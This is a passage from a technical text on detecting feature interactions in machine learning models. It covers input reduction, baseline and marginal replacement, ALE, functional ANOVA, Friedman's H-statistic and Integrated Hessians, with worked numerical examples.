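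Users produce unusual inputs by accident as well. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an image fails to upload by giving four leading AI models the questions from six benchmarks of visual understanding, without the images or any mention that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. In a separate test, models described details of nonexistent images in more than 60% of cases on average. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

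How well vision-language models answer without the image depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open-weight models on a benchmark with controlled phrasing. They answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. Even a model that does well without images may use them when they are available.

### Removing words

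Researchers have also deliberately constructed unnatural inputs to find out which features a model needs. An early example is input reduction, which Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) applied to language models in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They measured a word's importance by how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell when the word was removed. They then repeatedly deleted the least important word, recalculating importance after each deletion, for as long as the answer stayed the same.

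One model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People were much less accurate with the shortened versions than with the originals. On questions about pictures, for example, accuracy was 41% with the shortened versions, compared with 76% with the originals.

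Feng and colleagues attribute this result mainly to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the model to be uncertain about incomplete questions. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that the model used only "did" to answer the full question. After they trained the model to be uncertain about incomplete questions, its score on ordinary questions barely changed (from 77.4 to 78.0), but the average length of the shortened questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. As with the sum and the OR, two models can perform almost equally on ordinary inputs and behave differently on inputs outside the data.

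More recent language models also tolerate large deletions. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asks a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, which programmers use to cut a faulty input down to the part that still causes the fault. Six open-weight models could do without 65% of the characters on average, with a range from 38% to 87%. The text that remained often depended on the model. One model's shortened prompt produced no usable output from any of the other five, although other shortened prompts worked well on almost every model.

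Asking a language model which words affect its output is a poor substitute for these experiments. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed single words from a model's reasoning so far and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant", but the same model, when asked, predicted that the deletion would make no difference. Across four models and three sets of questions, the models made this mistake for between 11% and 80% of the words whose removal changed the next word.

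### Removing pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did a similar experiment with images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. A classifier "overinterprets" when it makes a confident decision based on pixels in which a person would see no evidence. For each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved the network's prediction and replaced the rest with the average value. One network classified 92.5% of the full images correctly, and the same share of the reduced images. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the reduced images got 19% right.

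Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the remnants. These networks were about as accurate on new remnants as ordinary networks are on full images. Their conclusion that the patterns are a genuine property of the data is probably too strong, because the original network had the whole image available when it selected which pixels to keep. The positions of those pixels may therefore reveal its answer even if their colours do not. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels, whose positions carry no such information, reached only 50–54% accuracy.

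Models trained on the same data can also behave very differently on the remnants. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same architecture and training data and a different random start was only 25.8% accurate on them. On full images, networks of this type are all about 95% accurate. Carter and colleagues describe the classification task as "highly underdetermined", meaning that many different rules fit the data.

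Later work finds the same variety in larger models. For each of 15 image classifiers, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the model's top class. The average set covered about 5% of the image for some models and 25% for others. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the overlap between each pair of the best models from five architectures was between 0.14 and 0.30.

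Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every image they tested this way was unlike the training data, because most of the image was blanked out. A large pixel set may therefore mean that the model uses much of the image, or only that blank areas disrupt the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by filling the removed areas with realistic content. With only 10% of the original pixels left, two classifiers still gave the target class average probabilities of 74% and 76%. The choice of replacement values also affects measurements of interactions.

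### Reliance is weaker than interaction

These experiments show that a small and sometimes strange part of an input can be enough to produce a prediction, but they don't measure interactions. Suppose the sum and the OR from the start of this section both predict "positive" when their output is above 0.5. For an input with both features, each model still predicts "positive" if either feature is removed, but not if both are. Input reduction would therefore end with a single feature for both models, although only the OR has an interaction.

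Calculating a double difference requires four numerical outputs. Input reduction usually compares the full input with what remains after the reduction, and it checks only whether the model's top answer has changed.

One of Feng and colleagues' observations does imply an interaction. A word's importance is how much the model's confidence falls when that word is removed. In a question about a competition to win free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. If the removed word had not interacted with any of the others, their importance, and therefore their order, would not have changed. So the removed word must have interacted with at least one of them, but the change in order doesn't show which one or how strongly.

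### Choosing a route

An analyst can choose a method by asking what its answer should depend on. If the question is about a particular trained model, the method must be able to give a different answer when the model that computes the sum is replaced by the one that computes the exclusive-or. Refitting can't do this, because it never uses the trained model. If the question is about the world, the answer must depend on real outcomes. Reading a trained model doesn't meet this requirement for feature combinations with no rows in the data, because the model's output there would be the same whatever happened to real people.

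An analyst listing the interactions of an existing model should therefore query it or read its weights. A surrogate is useful when there are too many combinations to query one by one, or when the weights aren't available. But it only approximates the model, so the analyst should check that the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on new variants, and then use the original model to compute the double difference for each reported pair.

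Someone who wants to know how two conditions jointly affect patients should use refitting, and will need outcomes for patients with both conditions. If the records contain none, the only option is to collect them. Training a new model and examining its interactions makes sense when people will use that model, as when a hospital replaces its old model with an explainable boosting machine. Otherwise, the result at best suggests an interaction in the data, which a refitting test should confirm.

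For each interaction on the list, it helps to record how many rows the data contain for each of the four combinations in the double difference. If a combination has no rows, the analyst should also note whether it is impossible or could appear in future data.

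## Choosing the feature values to combine

A double difference compares a feature's actual value with another value, which the analyst has to choose. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative, but a blood pressure, a word or a patch of an image has no natural "off" setting. Most trained models also can't return an output when an input is missing, so methods that query a model substitute another value for every feature they "remove". The substitute determines how realistic the tested inputs are, and sometimes whether the method reports an interaction.

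### Three ways to replace a feature

Let $F_S(x)$ be the model's output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values from the input $x$ and replacement values fill in for the rest. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is then

$$F_{12}(x) - F_1(x) - F_2(x) + F_\emptyset$$

where $F_\emptyset$ is the output with every feature replaced. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort a large number of explanation methods by which of three definitions of $F_S$ they use.

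| Replacement | $F_S(x)$ | Where the replacement values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $F(x_S, b_{-S})$ | One chosen value per feature, such as zero or the average |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[F(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | Real rows, whatever the values of the kept features |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Only rows that match the kept features |

Here $x_S$ stands for the kept values, $b$ for the baseline, $X$ for a random row of data and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Some papers call the marginal choice "interventional" and the conditional choice "observational".

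Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we want to remove weight for a patient who is 190 cm tall. With a fixed baseline, we might replace the patient's weight with the average weight of all patients. With the marginal choice, we try the weights of everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kg. With the conditional choice, we try only the weights of people who are about 190 cm tall.

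A fixed baseline needs the fewest queries, one for each $F_S$ and four for a pair. Fumagalli and colleagues use 512 rows for marginal averages in their experiments, or about 2,000 queries per pair. The conditional choice also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional choices agree. For a linear model, the marginal choice gives the same result as a baseline of feature averages.

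The result can depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider $F = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), two common methods give each feature a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), one of these methods gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. The interaction also falls from 1 to 0, because the first feature already has its baseline value and replacing it does nothing. For the same reason, an analyst who replaces image patches with black can't detect interactions involving a patch that is already black. Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the correct one.

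A baseline of averages can itself also be unrealistic. If a clinic treats only children and the elderly, it may have no patients near the average age.

The formula above also replaces every feature outside the pair. The alternative is to leave those features at their actual values. For $F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 if $x_3$ is replaced and 2 if it stays at 1, because $x_1x_2x_3$ then also contributes.

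### An additive model that appears to interact

Now let $F = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $r$. This model is additive, so all its double differences are zero. With $r = 0.8$, the two kinds of averaging give the following values at (1, 1).

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1.8 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | 1.8 |
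| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1.6 |

When only $x_1$ keeps its value of 1, the marginal choice averages over all values of $x_2$, whose mean is 0. The conditional choice averages over rows with $x_1 = 1$, where the mean of $x_2$ is 0.8. In general, the conditional output with one feature kept is $(1 + r)$ times that feature, so the interaction is

$$(x_1 + x_2) - (1 + r)(x_1 + x_2) = -r(x_1 + x_2)$$

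Fumagalli and colleagues derive a term of this kind for any linear model of two correlated normal features. The term measures overlap in the data. A high $x_1$ makes a high $x_2$ more likely, so the second value adds less information than it would alone. This may be worth knowing, but it doesn't describe how the model combines its inputs. If the correlation were −0.8, the term would be +1.6 instead of −1.6.

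The conditional formula can give a pair an interaction even when the model uses only one of the features. If $F = x_1$, the interaction is $-r x_2$. The formula can also give zero when the features do interact. For $F = x_1 + x_2 + 8x_1x_2$, the double difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 8, but with $r = 0.8$ the conditional formula gives $10 - 8.2 - 8.2 + 6.4 = 0$.

*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) gives a more extreme case, where $F = x_1x_2$ and the two features are always equal. Either feature alone then determines the product, so subtracting both main effects removes it twice. This leaves what looks like $-x_1x_2$, the opposite of the real interaction.

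### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general. They study Shapley values, which score a single feature by the average change in the output when it is added, over all possible orders of adding the features.

The first model was a linear model trained on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. It used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal Shapley value was zero, but its conditional Shapley value was substantial because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

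As an example where the model itself matters, they used a logistic regression that predicts whether a borrower will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is weak evidence because the test almost guarantees the result. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Still, someone who wants to know which changes would affect the bank's decision needs the marginal score.

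In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how well Shapley values identify the genes that affect a drug response. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of the values for 40 genes plus noise. They trained a lasso on this data, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values divide credit among the correlated genes.

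But marginal Shapley values for an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, worked about as well as conditional ones had for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the world can therefore choose a more suitable model instead of a different way to replace feature values.

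These results all came from linear models and single-feature scores, so applying the conclusions to interactions is an inference. The additive mortality model supports it. Marginal replacement would correctly give every pair of features an interaction of zero, while conditional replacement would generally give waist circumference and BMI a nonzero interaction, even though the model does not use BMI.

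There are two good arguments for the conditional choice. First, it can expose a stand-in for an excluded feature, as when a lender leaves out ethnicity but the model uses variables correlated with it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins. Second, the conditional score can be made easier to read. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits it into a part from the model and a part from feature dependence.

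The other argument is that marginal replacement queries the model on impossible inputs. This is the more serious problem for extracting interactions, because a flexible model can return almost anything for such inputs.

### What happens when correlated features are shuffled

A common way to draw marginal replacements is to shuffle one column of the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows describing pregnant men.

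In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, with no interactions. Five of the features, $x_1$ to $x_5$, had the same weight. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly in random forests, neural networks and linear models. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made these two look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in the forests and networks, and often more important than a feature with a 20% larger weight. The ranking was still correct in the linear models.

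A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. Nearly all the training points lay along the diagonal, so the corners where one feature is high and the other low were empty. In those corners, some trees in the forest predicted from points with a similar $x_1$ and others from points with a similar $x_2$, so the forest's output changed with $x_2$. Neural networks' predictions varied much more from one trained network to another in the empty corners than elsewhere.

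Hooker and Mentch studied single-feature scores, but this problem affects interactions at least as much, because two of the four outputs in a double difference between low–low and high–high come from these corners. Two networks with the same accuracy may therefore have quite different interactions. As with the earlier objection about scarce data, these interactions describe the networks rather than the process that generated the data.

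Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose restricting the shuffle. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Convert every feature to a normal distribution, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others, and record each row's prediction error.
3. Shuffle these errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
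4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values stay within the feature's observed range. They also preserve its relation to the other features if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence, meaning that the converted features are jointly normal. But unless the correlation is perfect, a Gaussian copula gives every combination some probability, so it can't rule out an impossible combination such as a pregnant man.

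Borgonovo and colleagues tried the procedure on a dataset of 506 Boston house prices, using a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features. Unrestricted shuffling gave an importance of about 220 to the share of land zoned for large lots and 95 to the crime rate. These scores are implausible, since the variance of the prices is only about 84. With restricted shuffling, both scores fell below 1. The Shapley value calculation for a house with a predicted price of 6 used model outputs as low as −1,000.

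The product terms probably caused this. When a model multiplies features, two extreme values that never occur together can produce a very large output. The random forest was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of observed prices and so can't fall outside the range of those prices.

### Double differences close to real rows

Restricted shuffling alone doesn't solve the problem of the additive model, because it produces conditional draws, and using those in the conditional formula would again give −1.6.

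The conditional formula produces the false interaction because its terms use different replacement values, not because it stays near the data. $F_1$ averages over the values of $x_2$ that occur with $x_1 = 1$, while $F_2$ averages over the values of $x_1$ that occur with $x_2 = 1$. A double difference that uses the same four corners in every term is zero for any additive model, wherever those corners lie, so one can place them near real rows without changing the rest of the calculation.

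Accumulated local effects (ALE) do this. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines them for single features and for pairs. For a pair, the calculation works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid.
2. For each row in a cell, set the two features to the four corners of the cell in turn, leave all other features alone, and compute the double difference.
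3. Average the double differences within each cell.
4. To get the value at a given point, add up the averages of all the cells from the lower left of the grid to that point.
5. Subtract the main effects and the overall average of the result.

Every tested combination is at most one cell away from a real row. For $F = x_1 + x_2$, each local double difference is zero, so the estimated interaction is zero however correlated the features are. ALE also estimates the main effects correctly, giving $x_1$ a slope of 1. Conditional averages give it a slope of 1.8 because they include part of the effect of $x_2$. Apley compares this error to omitted-variable bias, which occurs when a regression leaves out a relevant feature.

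ALE requires choosing a grid. Wide cells place the corners further from the data, and narrow ones contain few rows. A cell with no rows has no double differences to average, so the values beyond it depend on how the software fills the empty cell. Borgonovo and colleagues built an importance score from ALE and found that it was sensitive to the grid and ranked features incorrectly in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

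### Why the size of an interaction term depends on the data

The generalized functional ANOVA, which extends the decomposition from the first section to correlated features, is another way to account for correlation without introducing spurious interactions. It requires each pair term to be uncorrelated, under the data distribution, with every function of either feature alone. The main effects therefore account for as much of the output as they can, and the pair term contains only the remainder.

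In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) apply the same idea to two groups of features. They fit the best additive approximation to the function and call the remainder the "pure interaction". If the function is already additive, the remainder is zero however strongly the two groups are correlated.

They also show why scores based only on predictive power can't replace this step. In one simulated process, the outcome is the sum of two independent features. In another, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome is their sum plus $\sqrt{6}\,x_1x_2$. In both, either feature alone explains half the variance and the two together explain all of it, so the iLOCO score, which compares losses in accuracy, would be zero both times. But the pure interaction is zero only in the first process. In the second, it accounts for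 about a quarter of the variance.

The remainder still depends on the distribution. For $F = x_1x_2$ with standard normal features, the interaction's share of the variance is

$$\left(\frac{1 - r^2}{1 + r^2}\right)^2$$

For the same model, the share is 100% when the features are independent and less than 5% when their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are usually close together, so functions of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ reproduce most of the product.

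For models made of tables, such as explainable boosting machines, Lengerich and colleagues give a simple algorithm called purification. It subtracts the weighted average of each row from a pair's table and adds it to the main effect of the row feature. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. If the weights are uniform, one pass is enough. Otherwise, the total amount left to move at least halves with each iteration.

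Purifying the risk score from the first section (10, 15, 13 and 30) gives these interaction terms for three mixes of patients:

| Mix of patients | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups equally common | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 | 9 |
| One third neither, one third both, one sixth each with one | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | 8 |
| One in 10,000 with both, the rest equally common | +0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +11.989 | 0.014 |

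The double difference is 12 in every row, but the average square is close to zero in the last mix, which has the same rare combination as the example in the previous section. Reporting only the average square would make this interaction look negligible.

If no patient has both conditions, the cell for that combination has zero weight. The uniqueness result of Ferrere and colleagues assumes a density above zero throughout a rectangular region, so it does not cover cases where a corner is empty.

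### What staying near the data can miss

Methods that query only realistic inputs can't distinguish models that differ only on unrealistic ones, such as the sum, the OR and the exclusive-or of the previous section. They can also miss a sharp change in a region without data. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model contains a threshold far from every observed row, its slope at those rows may be close to zero even though its predictions range widely. These methods can miss an interaction for the same reason. For example, a fraud detector might block a payment only when the amount and the number of recent transfers are both far above anything in the test data, and ALE would report no interaction between them.

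Two scores are therefore useful, one computed with marginal or baseline replacement and one that stays near the data. If a double difference is large for distant values but ALE is flat, the interaction probably comes from unusual combinations, and the next step is to find out whether those combinations could occur. If both are large, the model also uses the interaction on ordinary inputs. The conditional formula is a poor choice for either score because it mixes the model's interactions with correlations in the data.

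### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature scores, so that readers know which assumptions produced the scores. For an interaction, the most important item is how feature values were replaced: the exact baseline, the rows used for marginal averages, or the method for making conditional draws. The study should also state whether the features outside the pair kept their actual values and, for a pair term from a functional ANOVA, which distribution was used as weights.

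It also helps to report the four outputs with the final score, so that readers can check whether the outputs are plausible. For example, outputs of 10, 15, 13 and 30 give an interaction of 12. If one of the outputs were a house price of −1,000, readers would see right away that the score may be unreliable.

The row counts from the end of the previous section belong next to the score too. With numerical features, few rows match a combination exactly, so the analyst has to count the rows within some distance of it and state the distance. In 10,000 rows of two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, about 360 are within 0.25 of (1, 1) on both features, but only about 7 are that close to (1, −1). A double difference between (−1, −1) and (1, 1) also uses the model's outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so half of its outputs come from combinations with almost no data. A double difference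 between (0, 0) and (1, 1) has well over 100 rows near all four of its combinations.

In a model with many features, hardly any row will be close to the combined input in all of them, so the count of nearby rows has to use the pair alone or the pair with a few features strongly correlated with it. A high count then doesn't guarantee that the whole input is realistic. Many patients may be 60 years old with high blood pressure, but if the baseline for the remaining features describes a healthy child, the model has never been trained on a patient with that combination of values.

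## Reading interactions from a model's predictions and derivatives

A double difference measures the interaction between one pair of features at one input. Listing a model's interactions requires a score for every pair, usually one that covers more than one input. Several procedures compute such scores using only a trained model's outputs or derivatives. They differ in which double differences they combine and in whether they square them before or after averaging.

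### Partial dependence tables

Partial dependence is the model's average prediction when the analyst fixes one or more features and leaves the others at their values in real rows. It uses the marginal replacement of the previous section. Gao and Sun turn it into an interaction score in four steps:

1. Choose a few values for each of the two features, such as 12 quantiles of a numerical feature.
2. Set the pair to one combination of these values in every row, average the predictions, and enter the average in a table. Repeat for every combination.
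3. From each cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean.
4. Average the squares of the resulting residuals. Gao and Sun call this average the energy.

The third step removes the main effects. The row mean and the column mean each include the overall mean, so subtracting both removes the overall mean twice. Suppose the small table from the first section holds average predictions and its cells have equal weight.

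| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Row mean | Residual at 0 | Residual at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 100 | 120 | 110 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 90 | 110 | 100 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 70 | 130 | 100 | −13.3 | +13.3 |
| Column mean | 86.7 | 120 | 103.3 | | |

The residual in the bottom right cell, for example, is 130 − 100 − 120 + 103.3 = 13.3. The average squared residual is 88.9. Its square root, 9.4, is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the output. It is the typical distance between this table and the closest additive one. An additive table has residuals of zero everywhere, however large or curved its main effects are.

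With 12 values per feature, a pair has 144 combinations, and each needs one prediction per row. Testing every pair among 50 features on 3,000 rows therefore takes about 530 million predictions. This is feasible for a small model. In Gao and Sun's experiments, one graphics card made about seven million predictions per second. A large language model would need far too much computation.

### Friedman's H-squared and its denominator

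The best-known score of this kind is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. Let $F_{jk}$ be the partial dependence on a pair, and $F_j$ and $F_k$ the partial dependence on each feature alone, all shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \left[F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}$$

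where $i$ runs over the rows of the data. On a table with fixed weights for its rows and columns, the numerator becomes the energy and the denominator the variance of the whole table. The example has a variance of 388.9, so $H^2$ is 88.9/388.9, or 0.23. In other words, the interaction accounts for 23% of the variation in the pair's joint effect.

Adding 100 to every cell in the second column makes the main effect of $x_2$ much larger but doesn't change the residuals or the energy. The variance rises to about 4,556, so $H^2$ falls to 0.02. A pair's rank by $H^2$ therefore depends on the main effects as well as the interaction.

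The opposite problem, a high $H^2$ for a negligible interaction, is worse in practice. Gao and Sun give the example of a model computing $10x_1 + x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_3x_4$, where each feature is −1 or +1 and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number left over from imperfect training. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ has an $H^2$ of 1/101, but $(x_3, x_4)$ has no main effects, so its $H^2$ is 1 however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. In general, $H^2$ ranks a pair with more energy below a pair with less exactly when the pair with more energy also has the larger ratio of main-effect variance to energy.

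Gao and Sun measured how much this harms the ranking on twelve functions with known interactions. They trained models with XGBoost, a library for boosted decision trees, and ranked every pair by $H^2$ and by the energy alone. The top 15 included 48% of the true pairs when ranked by $H^2$ and 88% when ranked by energy. Of the false pairs in the top 15 by $H^2$, 88% joined two irrelevant features. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by $H^2$. The other ten pairs in that top 15 had energies at least four orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair.

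Others had found the same problem. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy were surprised to find that the H-statistic missed the one real interaction in a standard test function and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), dropped the statistic's denominator after it produced several false interactions in a random forest. They still found a moderate false interaction between two features after making them correlated.

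The fitted models probably do combine these irrelevant features slightly. $H^2$ is correctly high because most of their joint effect is an interaction, but that joint effect is too small to matter. The energy is better for ranking pairs within one model, while $H^2$ remains useful for deciding whether two separate main-effect plots would misrepresent a pair already known to be important.

$H^2$ can exceed 1 under the formula above, which sums over real rows, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banking, gives the range as 0 to 1, which is right for a table with fixed row and column weights. In the earlier hospital example, three equally common groups of patients have scores of 10, 15 and 13, and nobody has both conditions. $H^2$ is 0.84 if the model returns 30 for a patient with both, and 1.69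 if it returns 35. The prediction for this missing combination affects the numerator through the averages $F_j$ and $F_k$, but it doesn't affect the denominator, because no row has that combination.

There is also no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. Software often computes $H^2$ on a random subset of the rows to save time, which makes the estimate unstable. *Package {hstats}*, for the R language, computes several versions of the statistic for single features, pairs and triples, and works with most kinds of model.

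### What averaging hides

Both scores average over rows before squaring, so opposite joint effects in different rows can cancel, as they do for the product $x_1x_2x_3$ from the first section.

In *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, Lee, Sood and Craven (2018) test each row separately. They change the first feature, the second, and then both, and check whether the two separate changes in output add up to the joint change. They then use a signed-rank test, which compares positive and negative discrepancies by size, to decide whether the median discrepancy is zero. For a classifier, they use the score before it is converted to a probability, because the conversion would itself create interactions. The test gives a p-value without refitting the model, but it also misses interactions whose positive and negative discrepancies balance. For $x_1x_2x_3$,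 for example, the median stays near zero.

Squaring each row's double difference before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. But it also lets small, erratic interactions accumulate, whereas averaging first would have removed them.

### Mixed second derivatives

For a neural network, derivatives can replace many separate queries. In one backward pass, the software that trains networks computes how the output changes with each input feature. A second pass through that calculation gives the mixed derivatives $\partial^2F/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ of one feature with all the others. The table of all second derivatives is the Hessian.

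A derivative measures only how the output changes very close to one input, so it can be zero where a larger step would reveal an interaction. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee show this with a network trained on exclusive-or. Its output is flat around all four combinations of the two features, so every second derivative there is zero, although the features interact strongly.

Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) have a more basic problem. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function. The second derivatives are therefore zero inside every region and undefined on the borders. Consider

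$$F = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

For yes-or-no features this is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the double difference is 1. But the slope in $x_1$ changes only at the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere else and misses the interaction. Derivatives are even less useful for decision trees, because the output is constant between splits and even the first derivatives are zero there.

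### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, address both problems. They first replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

(The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which would give the mirror image of the function.) A larger $\beta$ makes the curve closer to a ReLU. The replacement spreads each fold over a narrow band where the second derivative is nonzero. It needs no retraining, but it changes the model slightly, so the analyst should check that the outputs stay nearly the same.

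They then collect the second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Integrated Gradients, an older method for single features, averages a feature's slope along such a path and multiplies it by the change in the feature. Integrated Hessians applies the same operation to the resulting score, to find how much of feature $i$'s score is due to feature $j$. For two different features, this gives

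$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\left(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are integration variables, unrelated to the SoftPlus setting. In practice, a sum over points on the path replaces the integral. Janizek and colleagues find that about 50 points are enough for most problems, and that fewer than 300 were enough for every problem they tried.

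All the values, including a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature alone, add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In the exclusive-or network with both features on, the interaction terms are −5.48 and the single-feature terms are +5.48, for a total of zero. Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero here, as it does when both are off.

The values are not on the same scale as double differences. For $F = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the double difference is 1. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are each ¼. The method assigns the other half of the output to the single-feature terms, even though changing either feature alone from the baseline doesn't change the output.

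To test the method, Janizek and colleagues generated data with ten independent features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of 20 interactions chosen from the 45 possible pairs. They trained a network whose predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the outcome, and ranked its interactions by several methods. They then removed the top-ranked interactions from the data step by step, retrained, and measured how quickly the error rose. With interactions of the form $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$, the error rose faster for Integrated Hessians than for four other methods, including one that used the Hessian only at the input. Integrated Hessians also did better than these methods on the four other kinds of interaction tested, and about as well as two much slower scores based on Shapley values. Gao and Sun's comparison supports this result. On a SoftPlus network, Integrated Hessians placed 94% of true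 pairs in the top 15, compared with 95% for the energy.

Interaction scores can add information that a measure of accuracy doesn't give. For example, given "this movie was not bad", the pretrained language model DistilBERT predicted a positive review, and a smaller network trained from scratch predicted a negative one. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the smaller network had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "not". For text, the path runs through the numerical vectors that represent words, so most points on it don't correspond to any sentence.

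The straight path can also miss an interaction. Take $F = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The double difference is −0.5, because the output is 0.5 at (1, 0) and zero at the other three corners. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal on the path, so it never comes near the fold. With SoftPlus and $\beta = 10$, $\Gamma_{12}$ is only −0.017.

### Archipelago

Archipelago needs neither derivatives nor a smooth model. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, designed it to explain the prediction for a single input. It compares the input $x^*$ with a baseline $x'$, for which they use a blank token in place of each word or black in place of each image segment. The procedure for finding interactions is as follows:

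1. For each pair, compute the double difference between the pair's actual values and its baseline values, while all the other features keep their actual values. Square it.
2. Repeat with all the other features at their baseline values.
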